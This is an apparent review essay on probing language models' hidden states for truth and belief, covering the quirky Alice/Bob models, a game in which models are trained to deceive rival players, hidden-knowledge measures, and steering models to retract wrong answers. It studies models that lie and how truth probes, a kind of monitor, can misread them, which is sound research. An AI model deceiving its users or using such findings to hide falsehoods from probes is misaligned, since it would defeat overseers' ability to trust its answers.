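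The marks on the case might carry very little information about the object, because every other light source in the container also affects them, and anyone who didn't know about those sources would see only noise. The difficulty remains with photographic film, which would record the object clearly but does not know anything either. Flint's series also rejects physical resemblance between a map and its territory, and the tendency to lead to action, as complete accounts of knowledge.

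A truth probe's high AUROC shows that someone with the right probe weights can read the truth from the hidden states, just as someone with a good enough microscope might read the object's location from the case. Christiano and colleagues' list is more demanding, because it requires the information to contribute to the model's performance.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied the problem experimentally by training models that had the right answer but sometimes gave a wrong one. They prepared 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with two sets of labels. One set was correct, and the other followed a simple mistaken rule, which produced more natural errors than reversing labels at random. For addition, the rule accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so "24 + 13 = 47"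 counted as true. For capitals, it accepted whichever city had the most people in its region. For film and product reviews, it counted a review as positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

Mallen and colleagues then fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of the 12 sets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training rewarded each model for giving the correct answer when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and for following the mistaken rule when "Bob" appeared.

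Mallen and colleagues fitted seven kinds of probe to hidden states from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe could have learned to read either the correct answer or what the model was about to say. The researchers noted that these are the same whenever Alice is in the prompt. They can differ on Bob's prompts, so the researchers looked at the questions where Alice's and Bob's labels disagreed. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 would mean that a probe followed the correct answer perfectly, and an AUROC of 0 that it followed Bob's answer perfectly.

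In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the correct answer. To measure how well, Mallen and colleagues used the share of a gap that a probe recovers:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is that of a last-layer probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. The best method, a logistic regression that compared hidden states for the two possible answers, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling when the researchers moved it from Alice's prompts to Bob's.

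In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, because people can label only questions they understand. Averaged over models and question sets, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79. From these rounded figures, the best probe recovered 0.26 / 0.34, or about 76 per cent, of the gap between floor and ceiling, while Mallen and colleagues report 75 per cent.

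Results varied considerably around these averages. The recovered shares are meaningless for the datasets on capitals and book authorship, where the floor and ceiling were almost equal, apparently because the models had trouble learning Bob's rules. Later layers also behaved differently from middle ones, and some probes fitted there followed what the model was going to say. The researchers chose the earliest layer whose AUROC on the original kind of question was at least 95 per cent as far above chance as the best layer's. Unsupervised probes such as contrast-consistent search rarely followed the model's output, but they were less accurate to begin with.

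### What the quirky models separate

These results show that a truth probe need not follow the model's output. The probe still favoured the correct answer when the model gave Bob's, on questions harder than any in its training set. When given correct labels for Bob's prompts, probes could also read the correct answer from those prompts almost as well as from Alice's, with an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.867.

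The experiment rests on the assumption that the model believes the truth, so it cannot separate what the model believes from what is true. The researchers did not plant a false belief that the model held under both names. If a probe gives "24 + 13 = 37" a high score while the model, as Bob, denies it, the probe could be detecting either the model's belief or the truth. In the vault example, every item resembles the first or second row of the table, and none resembles the case where the thief fools the predictor as well.

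The ceiling of 0.87 leaves room for such items. On hard questions, even a probe trained on correct labels ranked some true items below false ones, so the models probably got some of these questions wrong or had no view. One could take the questions a model consistently got wrong as Alice and check whether the probe's output matched the model's answers or the correct ones. The published scores instead measure every probe against the correct labels.

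Another difficulty is that in four of the 12 sets, the question is whether Alice or Bob *thinks* a city is the capital, for example, rather than whether it is. If Bob thinks the biggest city is always the capital, "yes" is the correct answer about the biggest city even if it isn't the capital. The model has then said nothing false, and the probe, which tracks the fact about the city, isn't reading the answer to the question. The experiment still tests whether information about the city survives, but it is harder to describe the model's output as a lie or as conflicting with a belief.

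Mallen and colleagues remark that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, provided its errors differ from those of the model's output and of human labellers. This is a good standard for finding out what is true, since two sources with different errors can correct each other, but it is the wrong one for a probe of the model's beliefs, which ought to share the model's sincere mistakes.

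They also tried a method that records how the probes at all the layers score Alice's easy questions, then flags any later question with an unusual pattern of scores. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector can indicate that the model is producing its answer in an unfamiliar way, but not whether the answer is false or whether the model believes it is false.

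### Truth and the prescribed answer

Three years later, Jayabahu looked more closely at the choice that Alice's prompts leave open. In his game, where the model should tell allies a secret bit and rivals the opposite, probes fitted only to ally rounds had scored 0.006 as detectors of the secret on rival rounds. Jayabahu shows that the labels alone could produce such a score, so it need not mean that reward training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it.

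On ally rounds, a researcher who fits a probe for the secret and one who fits a probe for the prescribed answer use the same hidden states with the same labels, so they get the same weights. On rival rounds the labels are reversed. This turns each pair that a score had ranked correctly into one ranked incorrectly, and so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the secret.

A score of 0.006 for the secret is therefore also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

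Jayabahu also had to separate the prescribed answer from the letter the model writes. In his main experiments, each prompt gave a code, such as K for 1 and L for 0, which could change from one round to the next. If the secret was 1, the model should write K to an ally and L to a rival. A probe that had only learned to predict the letter would not do well at detecting either bit.

In four further runs, on models from three families, the model also learned to deceive rivals in at least 99.6 per cent of rounds. In all four, the final-layer probe fitted to ally rounds scored 0.056 or less for the secret. In two other runs, the model learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, so about half of its answers were false. The same kind of probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 in those two runs. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the secret, so a researcher could not have predicted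 from the labels which outcome she would get.

The results depended on the layer, as they did with the quirky models. In the runs where the final-layer probe was reversed, probes fitted to ally rounds at some earlier layers still ranked the secret perfectly. In the main model, probes fitted to both kinds of round ranked it perfectly from layer 4 onwards.

Refitting a probe for each new situation causes a related problem. Jayabahu gave the same Llama model 14 different system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. The scores for the secret on rival rounds ranged from 0.080 to 1 when he fitted a new ally-only probe for each prompt, but from 0.875 to 1 when he fitted one probe under a reference prompt and used it unchanged for all 14. The two Llama probes that were both perfect on ally rounds but scored 0.08 and 0.99 on rival rounds came from this comparison. A researcher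 who saw only the refitted scores might have concluded that some prompts made the model represent the secret less clearly.

His main recommendation is that researchers fit truth probes to both honest and deceptive rounds when they have labelled examples of each. He also recommends reporting one unchanged probe alongside refitted ones, varying the symbols that stand for each answer, and giving the rate of lying separately for each value of the truth, which would expose a model that always says the same thing. The first recommendation is the hardest to follow, because a person monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying has no labelled lies to fit a probe to.

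Following the advice still does not produce a probe for belief. Adding a mixed probe's direction to the main model's hidden states made at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers to rivals truthful. In another model, the ally-only probe's direction changed answers more than the mixed probe's did, although the ally-only probe was the worse detector. Jayabahu does not treat these interventions as a test of whether the model uses the bit, because they push every answer the same way. But they give no reason to think that it does, and the bit might be like the marks on the computer's case.

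The game also gives the model little chance to be wrong, because the prompt states the secret. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to work out the secret. One prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The model has to infer that the bit is 0. In a Gemma model that he instructed to deceive rivals, mixed probes did no better than chance until after layer 16, then rose to an AUROC of 1. The delay is some evidence that these probes read a result the model computes and not a copy of the prompt.

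Here the model could have made a mistake. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave allies the right bit in 86 per cent of rounds and gave rivals the wrong one in 64 per cent, yet from layer 32 the mixed probe ranked the held-out rival rounds perfectly. The model may always have worked out the bit but sometimes failed to follow the instructions. Or it may sometimes have got the comparison wrong, while the probe, which had learned from correct labels, still read the right result from the hidden states. If the model made such a mistake and then tried to lie to a rival, it would have told the truth by accident. We cannot tell which happened from scores against the correct bit.

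## Hidden knowledge: a probe that outscores the model's own answers

Jayabahu's prompts contained everything the model needed to work out the secret. But most questions people ask a model are about facts it can only have learned in training. A probe is often right about these facts too when the model's answer is wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) called this *hidden knowledge* in *Inside-Out* and proposed a way to measure it.

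### Ranking the answers to one question

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. It can change with the wording of the question, and a model that samples its words at random may answer "Paris" nine times and "Lyon" once. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compare many possible answers. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", they take the correct answers ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and a set of plausible wrong ones (other cities), and pair each correct answer with each wrong one. A scoring method then uses the model in some way to give every answer a number, and

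K = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of pairs).

A K of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording.

K is like AUROC but compares only answers to the same question. Suppose a score is 0.9 for every answer to an easy question and 0.1 for every answer to a hard one. Sampled answers to easy questions are more often right, so AUROC over all answers would be well above 0.5. But K would be 0 for every question, because the score never ranks a right answer above a wrong one to the same question.

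K penalises a score that accurately reflects a false belief, as training on correct labels does. It can therefore reveal hidden knowledge but not hidden false beliefs.

Gekhman and colleagues distinguish *external* scores, which use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens in its output, from *internal* scores, which may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can try every external score, so they tried three:

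- the probability that the model writes the answer in response to the question;
- the same probability adjusted for length, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage;
- *P(True)*, for which the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability of "correct" as against "incorrect".

The researchers tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. These are hard to guess, and each has one definite answer. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to every question from each model, and a separate language model compared them with a reference answer. People checked 1,080 of its verdicts and estimated that it was right more than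 99 per cent of the time. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64 per cent of questions, and in those cases the researchers added it.

### Training on questions the model answers correctly

The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state for a question followed by an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, filtered to avoid sharing facts with the test questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it took the most probable token at every step, and used that answer as the correct example. For the wrong example, they sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common, until the model gave a false answer.

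Gekhman and colleagues chose this method because the usual ones might teach a probe the wrong thing. If researchers label a model's own answers as right or wrong, most of the right ones will come from questions it knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. A probe could then do well by recognising familiar questions, which would not help it rank several answers to one question. If researchers invent wrong answers instead, the model will often assign them low probability, and the probe may learn to detect improbable text. Gekhman and colleagues present these as risks and did not test whether they would arise.

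Their own method has a drawback too. The correct example in the training set is always the answer the model favours, so truth and the model's preference coincide there, as they did on Marks and Tegmark's easy statements. Only the test questions can separate truth from preference, and they were hard enough to do so, because the models' most probable answers were right only 21 per cent of the time on average.

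### The Volvo B58

One of the test questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, and the correct answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's scores for six answers were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
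| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them puts "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) puts "Volvo" above two wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above three, with "Volvo Buses" tied with "BMW Group". A tie counts as a failure, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, even though Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

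The probe's highest score, however, is only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six answers, including the correct ones. The example therefore shows only that the probe scores "Volvo Buses" above the alternatives. A much cruder method, ranking any answer that shares a word with the question above the rest, would also have a K of 1 here.

### Answers the models never gave

The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to a K of 0.7 against 0.5. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one.

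For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never gave the reference answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. That figure falls to 7.2 per cent if it includes only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, at least for the questions about marriage. The comparison model judged about 315,000 answers to those questions, more than 200 per question and model, so a random ranking would almost never put the right one first. But the probe ranked the reference answer first for only about one in six of the questions where every sample was wrong. For the rest, the model may have lacked the fact, or the probe may have missed it.

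Gekhman and colleagues also let the probe choose among the sampled answers, which raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. They compare the models' difficulty to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

### A badly placed threshold

A probe might outscore a model's answers simply because the model turns a good internal score into a bad answer by putting its cut-off in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises, YES or NO. The model answered YES every time, though half the conclusions were invalid. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as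 a reversed claim.

A linear probe nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training set. Before concluding that the model had hidden knowledge, Villuri and colleagues looked at its *margin*, the score it gives to YES minus the score it gives to NO just before it answers. Anyone with access to a model's output probabilities can calculate this without a probe. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. But its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and it was above zero for every problem. The model says YES whenever the margin is above zero, so it said YES to every problem.

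The researchers then fitted a single new threshold for the margin on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect and worked in much the same way, moving the average margin to almost exactly zero while largely preserving the ranking.

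The probe's lead over the margin shrank as the models got larger, from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion one. The 8-billion model still gave fewer correct answers than the 4-billion one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are uninformative:

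| Regime | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new threshold |
| Concealment | about 0.5 | high | access to hidden states |
| Absence | low | about as low | nothing |

They tested the third with a puzzle in which an ant makes several moves on a grid and the model has to say whether it ended at a given position. The false positions were the true end points of other puzzles, so nobody could spot them without following the moves. With four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, both close to chance. With two or three moves, it was 0.59 and 0.70. The probe's lead is therefore not automatic, and it can be larger when a model has only partly worked out an answer.

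*Cognitive Dissonance* had already suggested in 2023 that *miscalibration*, in a broader sense, was the main reason probes outscore models' own answers. It compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were always more accurate, by margins of less than one percentage point to more than 20. They were also better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave to answers were closer to how often those answers were right. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three sets. The probes had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. Once fine-tuned on correct answers, GPT2-XL beat the probe on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points.

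Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model's output scores already contain most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge. This seems right for their logic problems, but a bad threshold cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. K compares answers without any cut-off, and P(True) is just another form of the margin. If *m* is the score for "correct" minus the score for "incorrect", then

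P(True) = σ(*m*),

where σ is the function that logistic regression uses. It rises whenever *m* does. Ranking answers by P(True) is therefore the same as ranking them by the margin, and moving the threshold changes neither ranking. The probe still had the higher K.

A better external score might narrow the gap. Villuri and colleagues found that the margin could fail badly when the model had to reply with arbitrary letters. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Gekhman and colleagues' P(True) question also asked for a letter, but with the more natural choice of "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. P(True) did well enough to show that the letters were not reversed in general, but a version that asked for words or included worked examples might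 have ranked the answers better. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external score, and they tested it against only three.

### Cues in the text of an answer

A probe can also outscore a model's answers because right and wrong answers look different. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, and then compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that saw only ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format. When they labelled answers by matching keywords, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With more careful labels from two other language models, the classifier beat the probe by 12 to 13 points on the 4-billion-parameter model. The classifier did well because the models failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise.

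*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a similar result for a model that runs its hidden states through the same layers several times. For each of 39 questions, a probe had to pick one of four answers, at least one of them right and at least one wrong. It picked a right answer 34 times, while random choice would average 23. A method that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it ended with a final-answer line did so 35 times.

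The answers in Gekhman and colleagues' study are short names, so fragments are less of a problem. But every correct example in the probe's training set had to match the name in the reference database exactly, while the wrong examples came from sampling that favours improbable text. The probe could have learned to recognise the format of a database entry, which would help it on the test questions where the researchers inserted the reference answer. Words shared by the question and answer could also help, since married couples often have the same surname. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with scores from the model's probabilities, but not with a classifier given only the text of the question and answer. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 40 per cent gap, or of the 9 per cent of answers that the models never gave, comes from such cues.

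### Another model's hidden states

Some cues are not visible in the text but are available to any capable model. For example, a musician who is obscure to one model is probably obscure to most, so a probe that detects obscurity can predict which questions a model will get wrong without learning anything specific to that model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect by fitting probes to a different model from the one whose errors they were predicting.

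The researchers took three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and tried to predict whether each would answer a question correctly. Each probe read a model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The researchers trained one probe on the hidden states of the model that would answer and another on those of a different model, using the same labels. The second probe had to use Llama's hidden states, for example, to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly.

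On the full test sets, another model's hidden states predicted correctness about as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones. If Llama's hidden states indicate that Llama will get a question right, they will usually be a good predictor for Qwen too.

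They therefore scored the same probes only on *disagreement subsets*, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the probe that read the model's own hidden states did better in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three sets of questions), but it had no advantage in mathematics. Its advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that the advantage comes from the model's own recall.

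The advantage was small. The figure of about 5 per cent that Ashuach and colleagues give is not a difference in AUROC but the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe covers:

(own AUROC − borrowed AUROC) / (1 − borrowed AUROC).

For Gemma on one set of trivia questions, in a version of the comparison that included a larger model, the lead was 0.034, or 6.8 per cent of the remaining distance to a perfect score. These figures imply that the borrowed probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53, both close to guessing. Selecting only disagreements also puts the borrowed probe at a disadvantage, because any information in the other model's hidden states about its own success now points the wrong way. But the same selection gave a model's own probe no advantage in mathematics, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

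This makes it doubtful that we can learn much about what a particular model knows from a probe that predicts whether an answer will be right. Much of the probe's signal seems to reflect familiarity. When the researchers reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept 54 to 75 per cent of their advantage over guessing.

The finding weakens K less, because K compares only answers to the same question, and the obscurity of the question cannot put one of them above another. But Gekhman and colleagues did not check whether Llama's hidden states would rank Gemma's candidate answers as well as Gemma's own do. If Llama's did as well, the ranking would not be specific to Gemma, and something common to both models, or the text itself, might be responsible. That would not show that Gemma lacked the facts, since both models could have learned who makes a particular bus.

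### Belief, stored information, or inference by the probe

Neither the threshold explanation nor the difficulty of the questions accounts for the gap in K. Cues in the text and an unfairly weak P(True) might account for some of it. If a gap remains after better controls, there are still three ways to interpret a probe that ranks "Volvo Buses" first while Gemma answers "BMW", and they lead to different predictions about what Gemma does with the information.

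If Gemma believes that Volvo Buses makes the B58 and merely fails to say so, the belief should also affect its other replies, for instance to someone who needs spare parts, and shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction should change those replies. Gekhman and colleagues did not run such tests, and the scores they did collect give some reason to doubt that Gemma has the belief. When they asked Gemma directly whether "BMW" was correct, it gave this a probability of 0.941, and it gave "BMW Group" exactly the same score as "Volvo Buses". Someone with a name on the tip of her tongue recognises it when she hears it and rejects the wrong names, but Gemma did not reject these.

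Ranking an answer first is also weaker than believing it. A detective can rank the butler first among six suspects without believing he did it. K measures only the order of the answers, but belief would also depend on whether the top answer was far ahead of the others and whether the model relied on it.

The second possibility is that the fact is *stored information*, which the model can retrieve in some circumstances but not when asked this question in this form. If so, a different prompt or more computation should bring the answer out, and there is good evidence that this often happens. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as *known* only if the model could answer four differently worded questions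 about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The best models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without first writing out their reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may elicit facts that seem accessible only through hidden states.

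In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models on questions about the same four subjects. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy was 55.4 per cent, compared with 45.7 per cent without reasoning. The filler contains no facts, so the gain must come from further computation on what the model had already stored. Recalling related facts also helped, but the final answer was more likely to be false when some of those facts were false.

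These results make it most plausible that at least some hidden knowledge is stored information. They do not establish this for the answers in the 2025 experiment, which used different models and a probe. The direct test would be to let those three models reason about the questions where the probe ranked first an answer the model had not generated, and about similar questions where it did not. If the probe is detecting stored facts, the models should answer more of the first group correctly.

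The third possibility is that the probe works out the answer itself, like the investor who profits from his uncle's bad predictions. It might combine hints that Gemma never combines, such as the question being about a heavy vehicle and one of the answers being a bus maker. If so, no change of prompt should bring the answer out reliably, and changing the hidden state along the probe's direction should not change what the model does with the fact. A linear probe is limited in what it can work out, but it is good at adding up hints.

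Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to separate the second and third possibilities in sums such as 327 + 471. They used 800 sums, about half of which Gemma 2 2B, a small model, had answered correctly. Simple probes could read the first digit of the correct total from the later layers more than 90 per cent of the time. A probe that could read the two numbers might do the addition itself, and other probes could read them at layer 5, digit by digit, with accuracies from 88 to 100 per cent. But no probe could read the total well at that layer. The researchers concluded that the probes were probably not adding, and that they refined "partial, noisy information" about the total that the model had computed but not fully used.

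The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The probes had only 560 training sums, which may be too few to learn addition even from numbers they can read perfectly. If so, their failure at layer 5 would show only that they had not learned to add, and the later layers might still not contain an answer the model worked out itself.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes to read the digit that the model was about to write, and these were right about 92 per cent of the time in the last layers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model got exactly half the test sums wrong and that each kind of probe was right on 90 per cent of all the sums. Even if all of a probe's errors fell among the sums the model got wrong, the probe would still be right on 80 per cent of those. The correct digit and the wrong one that the model wrote would then both be readable from the same hidden state in at least 60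 per cent of the model's mistakes. A researcher could conclude that the model knew the total or that it believed a false one, depending on whether they looked only for the correct digit or only for the written one.

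## Wrong answers the model does not take back: a truth-trained probe that follows the model's errors

In the arithmetic experiments, a probe learned to read either the correct digit or the digit the model wrote, depending on its training labels. Labels don't always determine what a probe learns to read. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yuqing Yang and Robin Jia trained probes on correct labels and applied them to answers that language models had given, many of them wrong. The probes were poor at predicting whether an answer was right, but much better at predicting whether the model would stand by it. Earlier studies, such as *Cognitive Dissonance*, found truth-trained probes to be more accurate than the models' own answers. Yang and Jia's probes seemed to share the models' mistakes, as a probe that reads belief would.

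### Answers that a model could have corrected

Suppose someone asks a model to name a politician who was born in New York City, and it answers "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. If the model gives the right birthplace when asked for it in a separate conversation, it has the information it needs to detect its mistake. Yang and Jia wanted to know how often a model in this position immediately takes its answer back without prompting. They call this *retraction*, whether or not the model then finds a better answer.

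They used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. The first asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, like the question about the politician. The second names a celebrity's little-known parent and asks for the child, which is harder for models than naming a celebrity's parent.

They sampled answers from each model and asked it separate questions about the people it had named, such as where they were born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, and a right answer only if all the replies were correct. Then they gave the model the original question and the answer, as if the model had just written that answer, and let it continue.

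The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 2 7B. A larger Llama model judged whether each continuation was a retraction, and agreed with human judgement on 77 of 80 examples. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25.8 per cent of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions, the highest rate for any model. The lowest was 1.5 per cent, for OLMo on the questions about parents. Retractions were usually justified. On the birthplace questions, 90 per cent of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B took back were wrong.

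Yang and Jia kept only the items that each model answered correctly when asked the separate questions. No probe could have been more accurate than those answers, so the probe's lower accuracy is unsurprising. The important question is whether its errors follow the model's behavior.

### Correctness and retraction

Yang and Jia trained their probes on 2,400 examples from three other sets of short factual questions, 800 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ. Half of the answers were correct, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong ones. At every layer, they fitted a linear probe to the hidden state after the answer.

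They then calculated two AUROCs from the same scores. One measured how well a high score predicted that an answer was right, and the other how well a low score predicted that the model would retract it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes predicted retraction much more reliably than correctness, and their ability to predict retraction emerged in the middle layers. The other two models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results. The paper claims in its introduction that the probes cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones on these questions, but in its results section it claims only that they do this less well than they predict retraction.

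Yang and Jia considered two explanations for why models do not retract some wrong answers. A model might recognise that its answer is false and not say so, or it might take the answer to be true. They accepted the second explanation because the probes give high scores to the wrong answers that models do not retract. On their reading, the probe measures a *momentary belief*, which can conflict with the knowledge a model displays when someone asks about the same person directly.

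### Steering a model towards retraction

A correlation between the probe's scores and retraction would not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Yang and Jia tested this by changing the hidden states. For each layer, they calculated the difference-of-means direction *v* from the correct and wrong answers in their training set. They then replaced the hidden state *h* at the last token of a new answer with

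*h* + α*v* or *h* − α*v*,

where α sets the strength. Adding the direction should make the model treat the answer as right, and subtracting it should make the model treat the answer as wrong. They made the change over a range of layers, such as 6 to 14 in Llama, and left all later tokens alone. To choose the strength and the layers, they used ten extra wrong answers and looked for the smallest change that worked while keeping the text natural.

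The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each model took back.

| Model | Questions about | No change | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | birthplaces | 25.8 | 92.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | parents | 14.8 | 76.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | birthplaces | 11.2 | 83.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | parents | 2.9 | 70.0 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | birthplaces | 13.2 | 76.2 | 0.2 |
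| OLMo 2 7B | parents | 1.5 | 74.2 | 0 |

Subtracting the direction made the models retract right answers too. The figures for Llama on the birthplace questions imply that it took back about 87 per cent of its right answers. Every model retracted over 70 per cent of all its answers, right and wrong, on every question set. A probe that reads belief should give this result, since a model that came to believe its right answer was wrong ought to take it back.

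This is good evidence that the models use something that lies along the direction, as Harding's use criterion and Herrmann and Levinstein's both require. It is also a better test than changing a verdict of "TRUE" to "FALSE", because the training data contained no retractions. But the direction they added and subtracted was the difference of means, while the scores came from a separately fitted probe. Marks and Tegmark found that two directions fitted to the same labels can have very different effects on a model, so the steering result may not apply to the probe.

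A direction could also make a model retract simply by making words like "not" more likely after the answer. Yang and Jia tested this by adding "is" after each answer, so that the model continued from, for example, "Hillary Clinton is". They then copied parts of the computation from a steered run into an unsteered one. When a model writes a new token, its *attention weights* set how much it draws on each earlier token, and its *value vectors* carry the information it takes from them. Copying only the answer's value vectors raised Llama's retraction of wrong birthplace answers from 57.4 to 97.8 per cent, as much as full steering did. Copying the most affected attention weights raised it only to 59.4. The steering therefore seems to change what later tokens receive about the answer, not just which word comes next. The effect was weaker on the questions about parents, where copying the value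 vectors gave a retraction rate of 55.7 per cent and full steering gave 82.3.

The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. Yang and Jia collected 188 wrong solutions by Llama to school word problems and steered the model near the first mistake in each. In one problem, a download has to restart from the beginning after an interruption, but Llama had calculated only the remaining 60 per cent. When they subtracted the direction, its solution accounted for downloading the whole file again. Subtracting the direction led to the right final answer in 37.8 per cent of the problems. But adding it, which should have made Llama more confident in the mistake, also did so in 17.6 per cent, so some of the improvement probably comes from simply disturbing the calculation.

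### Is a momentary belief a belief?

Asked to name a politician born in New York, a quiz contestant might blurt out "Hillary Clinton" because Clinton was a senator for New York, although she would have said "Chicago" if the host had asked where Clinton was born. We could say that the contestant briefly believed Clinton was born in New York, or that she never considered Clinton's birthplace and answered by association. In either case, she need not have held two contradictory beliefs at once, because she may not have connected her answer with what she knew about Clinton's birthplace.

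The same choice arises for the models. If a model's belief is what it consistently answers when nobody pressures it, as Ren and colleagues assumed, then the model believes that Clinton was born in Chicago, and a probe that scores the wrong answer highly is wrong about its belief. If the belief is whatever state governs what the model does next, the probe may be right. *Judgement* might be a better word than belief for a state that lasts for only one answer and changes when someone asks a different question. Such a state can still be wrong, and it differs from both the truth and the model's stored information.

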